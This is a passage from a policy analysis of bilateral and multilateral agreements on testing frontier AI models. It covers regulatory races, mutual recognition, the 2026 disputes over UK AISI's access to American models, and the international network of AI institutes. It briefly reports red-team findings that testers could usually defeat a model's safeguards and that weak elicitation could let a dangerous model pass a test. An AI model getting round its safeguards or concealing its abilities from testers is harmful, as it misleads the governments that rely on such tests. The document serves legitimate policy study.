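Now suppose a third country with lax rules takes business from both strict states, and each loses *x*. Each then gets 5 − *x* under the pact. Without the pact, both would be lax and get 0, assuming a lax state loses nothing to the third country, so the pact is worth keeping only while *x* is less than 5.

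The pact also becomes harder to enforce, because a state that breaks it gains 2 + *x*, the difference between 7 and 5 − *x*. If *x* is 3, losing market access must lower that state's payoff by more than 5 to deter it, compared with 2 when *x* is 0.

Bilateral agreements can shift an activity to places they don't cover, as happened with tax havens. In April 2009 the G20 countries threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, almost a third of them with other havens. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used confidential data on bank deposits to trace where the money went. A treaty between France and Switzerland, for instance, would reduce French residents' deposits in Switzerland by about 11% and increase their deposits in havens that had no treaty with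 France. Two years after the crackdown began, the total held in havens was unchanged.

A much wider agreement still left a gap. In *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) studied a system under which countries automatically exchange information about bank accounts. Deposits in tax havens fell by 11.5%, or about $45 billion by their estimate, but deposits in the United States, which had not joined, rose by about $55 billion. These were short-term effects. The EU Tax Observatory's ten-year review, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026), concludes that the system has significantly reduced the scope for cross-border tax evasion.

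AI developers are less mobile than bank deposits. A developer that moves abroad may have to take its researchers with it, and it will still want to sell in the countries it left. If those countries' rules apply to every model sold there, the developer can't avoid them by moving. Strict states would therefore probably lose fewer developers to a third country if they regulated the sale of models than if they regulated only training within their borders.

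Models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, are a harder case because they can reach users in a country with strict rules without a sale that its regulator could block. That country may therefore bear the risk even if it loses no business.

### Choosing the easier tester

Mutual recognition, under which each state accepts the other's tests for its own legal purposes, can itself start a race to the bottom. Suppose two countries each require a demanding test that costs a developer 10 units in money and delay, while an easier test would cost 4. The table shows a developer's total cost of selling in both countries.

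| | Each country requires its own test | Each accepts the other's test |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests are demanding | 20 | 10 |
| One country drops its test | 10 | 10 |
| One country makes its test easier | 14 | 4 |

With recognition, a country that drops its test saves the developer nothing, as expected from the fourth premise, but a country that makes its test easier still saves the developer 6. Countries therefore still have an incentive to weaken their tests, though not to abolish them.

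Weakening a test also does more damage when other countries recognize its results. If each country does its own testing, an easy British test reduces protection only in Britain. If the United States accepts British results, a model that would fail the American test can enter the American market with a British pass. American officials might not notice that the British test had become weaker, because British testers could weaken it by putting less effort into elicitation. In the 2024 pilot with Llama, differences in elicitation changed a reading score by more than nine points.

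The two governments could limit this by agreeing on a minimum standard for tests. If no acceptable test cost less than 9, a country that made its test easier would save the developer at most 1. The minimum would have to cover the tasks, scoring and testing effort, as well as the result a model must achieve. Otherwise, a lenient tester could pass a dangerous model by not trying hard to draw out its abilities.

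Some companies choose their regulators when the law lets them. The insurer AIG bought a small savings and loan company, which brought it under the US Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator with a reputation for leniency. A frontier developer could switch more easily if it only had to book its test in another country. UK AISI depends on developers for early access to models, and it could lose that access if they preferred a more lenient institute.

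The European evidence is more reassuring, though thin. Radaelli found in 2004 that the effect of mutual recognition on national standards was still largely unknown. He cites Susanne Schmidt's study of insurance and road haulage in France and Germany, which found very little competition between national rules.

Recognition could also lead governments to test too little. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) considers a system in which regulators serve several jurisdictions. Poorer countries could benefit from oversight that richer ones pay for, but governments as a whole might then invest too little in it. Similarly, if Britain and the United States can use each other's results for free, each has a reason to do fewer tests. An agreement would therefore need to settle how much testing each country must do.

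### How often states race, and in which direction

Races to the bottom between states seem uncommon. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance, and banking and finance. For a race to occur, companies must move in response to differences in regulation, and governments must set their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that these two conditions are rarely both met. When countries' rules did converge, the cause was more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation.

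Companies have many other reasons to choose a location, including labour costs, access to customers and an established industrial base. Those that operate in several countries may find it cheaper to follow the strictest standard everywhere. Radaelli cites evidence that German and American companies used the same environmental standards in developing countries as at home.

However, researchers at the Max Planck Institute in Cologne documented cases in which governments deregulated to compete, and some policies whose standards would have been higher without that competition. The legal scholar Swire argues that competition between US states would probably lead to significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards. If he is right, researchers may find few races partly because minimum standards already prevent them. Frontier AI has no comparable international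 minimum.

Competition can also push standards up. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state, whose large market and strict rules influence producers elsewhere. A carmaker that wants to sell in California must meet its standards, and may find it cheaper to build all its cars that way. It then has a reason to support the same rules at home, because they would impose costs on competitors that don't export. Radaelli judges that the evidence favours Vogel's account over the race to the bottom, but warns that the effect depends on particular conditions and doesn't imply a general race to the top.

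*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out the conditions for the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules through markets. A jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a willingness to apply strict rules to things that can't easily move, such as consumers. Companies must also gain more from following one standard worldwide than from following several. They can then choose to adopt the European standard everywhere, even if foreign governments don't change their own laws.

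Bradford argues that the upward pull of the California effect extends to areas such as privacy and competition law. Some earlier scholars thought it reached only a small set of environmental laws. She also rejects the charge that the EU practises "regulatory imperialism", because she sees its influence abroad as largely a by-product of building its internal market.

The EU's market is large enough to influence AI developers, but it is less clear that they would follow one standard worldwide. A European testing requirement could have benefits elsewhere, because what a company learns about a model is useful wherever it sells that model. Still, the company can use different safeguards in different countries or withhold a model from some users. Governments can also restrict access. Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models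 to any foreign national.

Some forms of recognition could weaken the pressure to raise standards. If the EU treated laxer American requirements as equivalent to its own, American developers could sell in Europe without meeting European standards. They would also lose a reason to support such standards at home. The EU could avoid this by accepting American tests but applying its own limits.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

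In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The delay became law in July 2026, with new deadlines of December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the law's introductory text attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow setup of national authorities. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the postponement was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

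Foreign competition was nevertheless part of the official case. Europe's competitiveness was a stated goal of the wider package, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. TRT World also relays reports that American and European technology companies lobbied and that Washington raised concerns. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites an analysis by two campaign groups that found 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. This suggests that companies had better access than NGOs, but not that the Commission expected them to leave Europe.

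The practical explanation is also credible. The Decoder quotes an IT lawyer, Joerg Heidrich, who thought the original August 2026 deadline was practically impossible to meet. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act overregulates, dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic. Competition probably made the EU more willing to delay, but the missing standards were a reason to delay even without a foreign rival.

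The delay also did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and which the Commission gained the power to enforce with fines a year later. Bilateral agreements on frontier models would therefore not have addressed the part of the law that the EU postponed. Better standards for high-risk systems might have, since the lack of such standards was one of the official reasons for the delay.

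The postponement could also speed up competition between companies. Most high-risk systems that reach the market before the new deadlines will be exempt from the rules unless their developers significantly modify the systems. Soares quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, as warning that this gives companies an incentive to release the riskiest systems early.

Some US states have added rules for frontier AI developers. California enacted a law in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, and Illinois has since adopted one that will require audits from 2028. These laws don't fit a race to the bottom, and the states probably didn't pass them to attract foreign developers.

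*The Race to the Middle* (2025), a general account of lawmaking by American states, suggests why other states might copy such laws. Companies like familiar rules, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and a state whose laws are similar to those of most other states is less likely to provoke federal intervention. These incentives could make state laws similar without making them especially strict.

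In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global AI principles and standards. US President Donald Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. The US government also asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until an American review was complete. The same report attributes this request to security concerns, not to a wish to attract AI companies.

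OpenAI and Google have both cited competition in arguing against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes their arguments, quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development abroad, to places with little oversight, and Google's claim that policy decisions will determine the outcome of a global AI competition. Google's argument is also about preserving an American lead.

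A pact with Britain would do little about a race for national leadership in AI. The United States could trust Britain completely and still refuse to slow its own companies for fear that China would overtake them. The United States also directly pressures other countries over their rules, since one of CAISI's tasks is to guard against what Washington considers burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. Britain's testing partner could therefore also press Britain to weaken its rules.

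### Whether a memorandum can change incentives

Based on the game, one could object that the existing agreements don't change governments' incentives. A memorandum imposes no fines or trade penalties, so a government that wants lax rules can still adopt them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research by Hoffman and others which found that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms.

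Supporters can reply that shared evidence makes lax rules harder to defend. If British and American testers jointly report that a model can help with a serious cyberattack, ministers in either country can't easily dismiss the finding as foreign propaganda or the work of one careless laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues similarly argue that audits of companies' security and governance would increase transparency and press them to prioritise safety.

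In the game, this evidence would impose a political penalty *e* on a state with lax rules. If *e* were more than 2, the state would get less than 5 if it were lax while its partner was strict, and less than −2 if both were lax, so it would do better to be strict in either case. Losing market access has a weaker effect, because it deters a state only when its partner is strict.

A smaller political penalty could still help. If *e* is 1, an additional loss of market access worth more than 1 is enough to stop a state from undercutting a strict partner. The reply therefore doesn't require joint tests to solve the whole problem.

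Shared test results can build support for stricter rules only if people learn what the tests found and care about it. The British institute withheld its biology results from both joint reports of 2024, so voters and legislators could not use them to argue for stricter rules. Some shared evidence may make lax rules easier to defend. An official who opposes new restrictions could cite the finding that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models as proof that there is no urgent foreign threat.

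There is little evidence for the reply so far. In 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes reported that they could usually defeat the safeguards they tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but neither government has since required testing of frontier models.

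## Who decides which models can be tested

Two governments can test a model together only if both have access to it, and the case for bilateral agreements assumes that they will. But American companies own most of the leading models, and in September 2026 the US government reportedly asked two of these companies to withhold new models from British testers.

### The developer's permission

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, both rely on voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms.

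The British institute benefited from goodwill at first. In April 2026 Anthropic let it test Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that no other government body outside the United States received the model for safety testing. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was among a handful of organisations with early access to "both Mythos and Fable", two of Anthropic's model lines (debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

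Developers also benefit, because the institute finds flaws they can fix. The British institute has far more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A company that wants a thorough outside test therefore has good reason to go to Britain, but it can withdraw from testing at any time.

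### The home government's permission

A developer's own government can override its decisions about who may test its models. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued an export control directive that told Anthropic to cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because it could not easily comply otherwise, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban extended to cyber defenders in partner countries. As worded, the directive would also have barred British testers, even if Anthropic had promised them access. The Commerce Department lifted the directive on 30 June.

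Since then, Washington has mostly made requests instead of giving orders. Later in June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An executive order that month ruled out a licensing regime and provided for a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. OpenAI executives said this process did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, a press article reposted by the University of Georgia.

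By August the White House was choosing which organisations got early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's most advanced models, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The June directive that shut down Anthropic's models had given companies a strong reason to treat government requests as mandatory.

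The planned American review applies only to closed models, which their developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Britain can test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 without anyone's permission once its developer has published the weights.

### The EU's power to demand access

The European Union can legally require developers to give access to their models for testing. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance. It can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation and can demand access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including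 the source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power is better suited to checking a model already on sale than to getting early access to a new one. The Act's duties fall on developers that offer their models in the EU, so a developer that keeps a model out of Europe may avoid them. The power also belongs to the Commission, not to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September 2026, after months of talks, and still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

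A European fine would also do little to counter an American export order. If the two conflicted, a developer would have to break either EU or American law, or withdraw its model from the EU.

### How Britain lost access, and how it came back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did receive Mythos 5.1.

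The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Separately, Byrne (2026) objected in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that his committee had been trying to arrange a meeting with the institute since July.

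Anthropic's reasons are less certain. The company said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations. The Greek outlet Reporter.gr reports in *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* that the company was working with the US government to widen access. That suggests the government had a say in who received the model, but does not establish who made the original decision.

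On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's account of the report. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, Business Standard reports, but the White House did not immediately comment. ITPro understood the request to cover Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. Neither company told ITPro whether this was right.

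Some later accounts treat the request as the cause of the Mythos 5.1 decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says so outright, while Mint wrote more cautiously that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request". Mint's wording fits the evidence better, since Anthropic has not publicly given the request as its reason.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. His example did not prove that UK AISI had regained its earlier access, because Gemini is a Google model and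 the White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

Stronger evidence came on 1 December, when UK AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released about two weeks before the results were published, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. British testers therefore had access to at least one major American model before its release, after the reversal. The tests do not show whether Anthropic has also resumed sharing its most powerful models.

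Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days, measured from the model's release.

### Securing American systems first

A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a sensible concern about models that are good at hacking, because anyone with access to them may find unknown flaws in software that American agencies use, and the agencies need time to repair those flaws. Testers can pose a particular risk because they often get models without the usual safeguards.

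The official also said this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems to conflict with UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials finished their review first and the British still had time to test the model before its release.

The British government replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". The December tests support this. UK AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours the first time the institute used it as a test (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). The network had no human defenders, so a well-guarded company might hold out better. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still warned that some British business networks could now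 be at risk, and told organisations to review their defences urgently. Such a warning is most useful if it comes before attackers can get the model.

An American review that comes first can still leave time for a useful British one, depending on how long it takes. Suppose a developer hands over a model 30 days before release and won't move the date. If the American review takes 20 days, Britain has 10 days left. That may be enough for the institute's light, automated round of testing, which takes one to two weeks, but not for a deep evaluation, which takes several weeks. If the American review takes all 30 days, Britain gets the model on the day of release. If both countries start at the same time, each has the full 30 days, but American agencies lose their head start on repairs.

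Britain could rely on the American results while it waited, but it would be unable to check them independently. European regulators were in a similar position when they missed the danger of MCAS in the Boeing 737 MAX. CAISI's smaller budget makes this more concerning, although other American agencies may also take part in the reviews.

Some observers doubt that security was the only motive. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, according to the Financial Times. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Washington would probably not have reversed its refusal within weeks if it were determined to keep American models at home. But it could refuse again, and Narayan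 himself said that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The memorandum and the technology deal

The 2024 memorandum of understanding played no visible part in the dispute. The published summary includes no commitment to give either government access to a model, so a request to withhold one did not break any of its stated terms. The request also came from a White House office outside both institutes.

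British ministers don't seem to have used the memorandum to get access back either. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives talk. In his letter to Parliament, de Zoete stressed the institute's "trusted relationships", which he said allowed it to test a range of important models.

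Two years of joint work under the memorandum may have helped build the trust that the lobbying relied on, and CAISI staff who knew the British testers might have argued for them in private. But Britain and the United States had exchanged secret intelligence for decades before either had an AI institute, and that relationship could explain the reversal equally well.

The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 offered no more protection, since its paragraph on the two institutes does not mention access to models. The deal was also linked to separate economic talks, which left it vulnerable to trade disputes. The United States suspended it in December 2025, reportedly out of frustration with British trade barriers such as food rules.

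The suspension had no obvious effect on testing. UK AISI received Mythos Preview four months later, and the two institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their cooperation apparently did not depend on the deal, which limits the harm a trade dispute can do, but also means the deal had given them little that a suspension could take away.

Trade and regulation could still enter future disputes over access, because a country that needs another government's permission to test models is less able to refuse that government's demands on other matters. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less. That was his own view, and the press accounts of the reversal mention no such concession.

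### Ways to make access more secure

The dispute prompted calls for a firmer basis for testing. Four possible remedies address different obstacles.

| Remedy | If the developer is unwilling | If Washington objects | If the model is not offered in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A British law requiring tests before sale | Strong pressure | Some pressure, through the lost sales | Little effect |
| Government purchase of tested models only | Pressure on companies that want public contracts | Little effect | Little effect |
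| Pooling with other states | More pressure, from a larger market | Some pressure | Little effect |
| A firmer American promise | Little effect | Direct help, if Washington keeps its word | Possible help |

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law would work well against a company that only found testing inconvenient. If a developer earns £100 million a year in Britain and a test costs it £5 million in money and delay, it will take the test. But if giving Britain the model would also cost it £500 million in American contracts, it will leave the British market instead. And if the United States forbids the transfer outright, the developer can't comply without breaking American law.

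The law would still give the developer a reason to press the US government for permission, because without it the company and the American economy would lose British sales. The law would not have helped with Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic had no plans to offer that model in Britain.

Britain could use its purchasing power without passing a law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that UK AISI help set testing requirements for AI in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation body certify British firms to meet the resulting demand for testing. Public buyers could then refuse models that lacked an approved test. This would protect the services that use those models, but the testing could happen after a model's release. The approach is therefore better suited to deciding what the government should buy than to learning in advance what an attacker might soon be able to do.

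Countries without frontier developers could also pool their markets and testers. In the example, ten countries with a combined market of £1 billion could outweigh the £500 million in American contracts, although Washington could increase the penalties for defiance or ban the transfer. Prime Minister Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries in November 2026, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But the group would still need access to unreleased models, and American officials may be less willing to share a model with a group that will distribute it among its members.

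Britain may also hesitate to organise such a group. *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026), from the Armenian outlet mitk.am, quotes an unnamed source who described British worries that signing formal AI agreements at this stage could alienate the White House. If that account is right, dependence on American models affects Britain's diplomacy as well as its testing.

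A firmer American promise would most directly address what happened in September. The two governments could agree that American agencies review a model first but finish within, say, ten days. If the agencies needed longer, they would explain why and give UK AISI their results in the meantime. The 1998 recognition agreement between the United States and the European Community has similar deadlines. Even a non-binding deadline would help, because the British would know when to complain and American officials would have to justify a delay.

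In return, Britain could offer to send UK AISI's findings to American agencies before anyone else, giving them more help in finding the flaws they want to repair. It could also accept stricter rules on who handles a model and where. The promise would still be only as reliable as the president who made it. Narayan has argued that Britain needs to develop more AI technology itself, and the government has committed £1.6 billion to that aim, including £500 million for British AI companies. A successful British developer would give UK AISI a frontier model it could test without American consent, and would give Washington a reason to want reciprocal access.

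## Two parties or many

Britain's trouble in September 2026 came partly from depending on one partner. A larger group of countries might offer more security. The fifth premise in the case for bilateral agreements is that terms agreed by two governments spread to others.

### Forty-five agreements or nine

The Network has ten members, so linking every pair would take 45 bilateral agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2). An eleventh member would need ten more. If one member serves as a hub and the others sign only with it, nine agreements are enough, and a newcomer needs only one.

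The hub gains power from this arrangement. Each of the other nine negotiates alone with a partner that has eight alternatives, so the hub can offer everyone its own text and methods. That keeps the terms consistent, but the whole structure depends on one government. If the hub leaves, the other nine have no agreements left, whereas in a full web of 45 agreements they would still have 36 among themselves after any one member left.

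Separate agreements can also leave gaps between countries that share a partner. Suppose Britain and Australia align their methods until their scores for the same model differ by at most 3 points, and Britain and Canada do the same. Australia and Canada could still differ by 6 points, because one might score the model 3 points higher than Britain does and the other 3 points lower. A common protocol could keep all three countries within 3 points of each other.

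Two governments can agree more easily than a larger group can. If each government has a 95% chance of accepting another's proposal, a proposal between two governments passes 95% of the time. If the other nine members of the Network must all accept it, and they decide independently, it passes about 63% of the time (0.95⁹). To get everyone to accept a proposal, groups often make the text vaguer.

### How the agreements spread

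Other agreements soon followed the US–UK memorandum of April 2024. That month the United States and the EU announced that their institutes would jointly develop tools for evaluating models, as Courtney Lang recounts in an analysis for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Britain and Canada announced a partnership in May. On 21 May, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*.

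Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the Network at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. NIST reports that the US Commerce and State Departments hosted the meeting and that the Network announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content.

The members renamed the Network a year later, after talks in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's "evolving priorities". The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs.

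More countries signed bilateral agreements in 2026. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May, under which their institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, including in cyberattacks, and work on international best practice for testing. The British technology department's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement could lead to staff exchanges. Australia's institute was new, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*, so it could start with a partner that had more than two years of experience.

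In July the Canadian and South Korean institutes signed a memorandum to exchange information on evaluations and support interoperable standards for them (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). Australia and Canada have a similar agreement. In November Britain signed a joint statement with Norway, which is not in the Network. The statement covers AI security, computing power, defence and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

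These examples account for six of the 45 possible links within the Network, and there may be others. Britain and Canada each take part in three of the six, so these links have no single hub, though Britain has done the most to become one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI, often with British help. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, and that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

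If Australia and Canada relied on a British hub to test unreleased models, an American refusal to give Britain access would leave all three countries without results.

It is also doubtful that the bilateral agreements created the Network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) traces it to the Seoul statement, itself an agreement among many states. Lang writes that the Seoul statement built on existing bilateral agreements, and the United States and Britain had promised in their memorandum to seek wider cooperation. But the Seoul summit came only seven weeks after the two countries signed the memorandum, too soon for other governments to have learned much from how it worked. The Bletchley summit of November 2023 probably encouraged both the first bilateral agreements and the Network.

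In 2026, work in the Network may in turn have contributed to bilateral agreements. Canada and South Korea had worked together in the Network for more than a year and a half before they signed their own memorandum, as had Australia and Britain before signing theirs. A group can introduce institutes to each other, and those that work well together can then cooperate more closely in pairs.

Testing methods did spread, but mostly from individual countries. Britain had developed Inspect before it signed the US–UK memorandum, and the Network's guidance on automated tests builds on an American draft. The 2024 pilot supports the fifth premise better. In it, the United States and Britain compared their methods with Singapore's, and the Network then adopted common settings for its next round of hacking tests. However, that work involved three countries and took place within the Network.

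### When the United States stayed away

The United States took a smaller part in each of the Network's three joint exercises than in the one before.

| Exercise | Leaders | American part |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Helped lead it and ran tests |
| Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Gave input and analysis on the hacking tests |
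| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Not named |

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) names the Americans among the leaders of the pilot. American staff also helped with the hacking tests in the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first account of it. Vij and colleagues list nine participants without the United States, but their report covers only the language tests. For the third exercise, the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names every member except the United States.

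The US government does not seem to have explained its absence. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, cancelled plans for US AISI staff to attend the Paris summit that February, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). The cancellation fits a general loss of interest in the Network, but it concerns one trip and can't explain why the institute was missing from tests in July that staff could have run from their own offices.

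The Americans had returned by December, when CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI as the Network's founder and says it takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In this period the United States influenced the Network's written guidance, though it had not run a test in the joint exercises since the pilot.

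The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is weak evidence that America's tie with Britain was stronger than its tie with the Network. The two countries had not published a joint evaluation for 19 months before it, so bilateral and Network testing had stopped at about the same time. The United States also hosted the Network seven months before the assessment.

The two institutes kept working with the same companies in 2025, and that contact may have made it easier to resume joint testing. A bilateral tie can apparently survive a pause in joint testing. But the US government's priorities explain the pattern at least as well as the number of partners does. It joined Britain in testing a Chinese model when that suited it, and two months later asked American companies to withhold their new models from British testers.

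The assessment of Kimi K3 is still the best evidence that two governments can act quickly. They published it a week after the model's release, whereas the full report on the Network's language tests came out 11 months after the exercise. The State Department's former head of AI diplomacy argues in Just Security that the assessment proves the US government can test new models with allies and publish within days. The official also recalls that CAISI, working alone, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the government then held the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. Having fewer parties therefore doesn't guarantee speed, and the three institutes in the Network's pilot went from testing to publication within about two months.

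### Countries and languages outside the pair

Most countries use AI models but host no frontier AI developer. If such a country stays outside the agreements, it can still read the institutes' published work for free, but it has no say in what they test and doesn't see the results they hold back, such as Britain's 2024 findings on biology. It also can't easily demand its own tests, because a developer loses little by ignoring a small market.

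English results may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other languages. If a model's safeguards fail for 5% of harmful requests in English and 15% in Kiswahili, a government that relies on the English figure underestimates the risk to Kiswahili speakers by a factor of three. Britain and the United States have little reason to look for such a gap. The Network covered ten languages in 2025, including Farsi and Telugu, although neither Iran nor India is a member. Its reviewers found that automated graders made mistakes especially in languages with less training data, and gave these two as examples. Telugu has tens of millions of speakers, and many languages have far less data than it does.

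Belonging to a larger group solves only part of the problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over the design of a test from authority over the infrastructure it needs, such as computers, funding and access to models. Within design, it also distinguishes contributing tasks or translations from helping to decide what counts as harm, which measures to use and how to analyse the results.

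Adan and colleagues applied this distinction to all ten members' documented roles in the joint exercises. Kenya, the only African member, began by marking replies. By the third exercise, its researchers were building tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translating test data into Kiswahili and helping to analyse the hacking tests. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise, while the institutes that led the exercises also ran the models.

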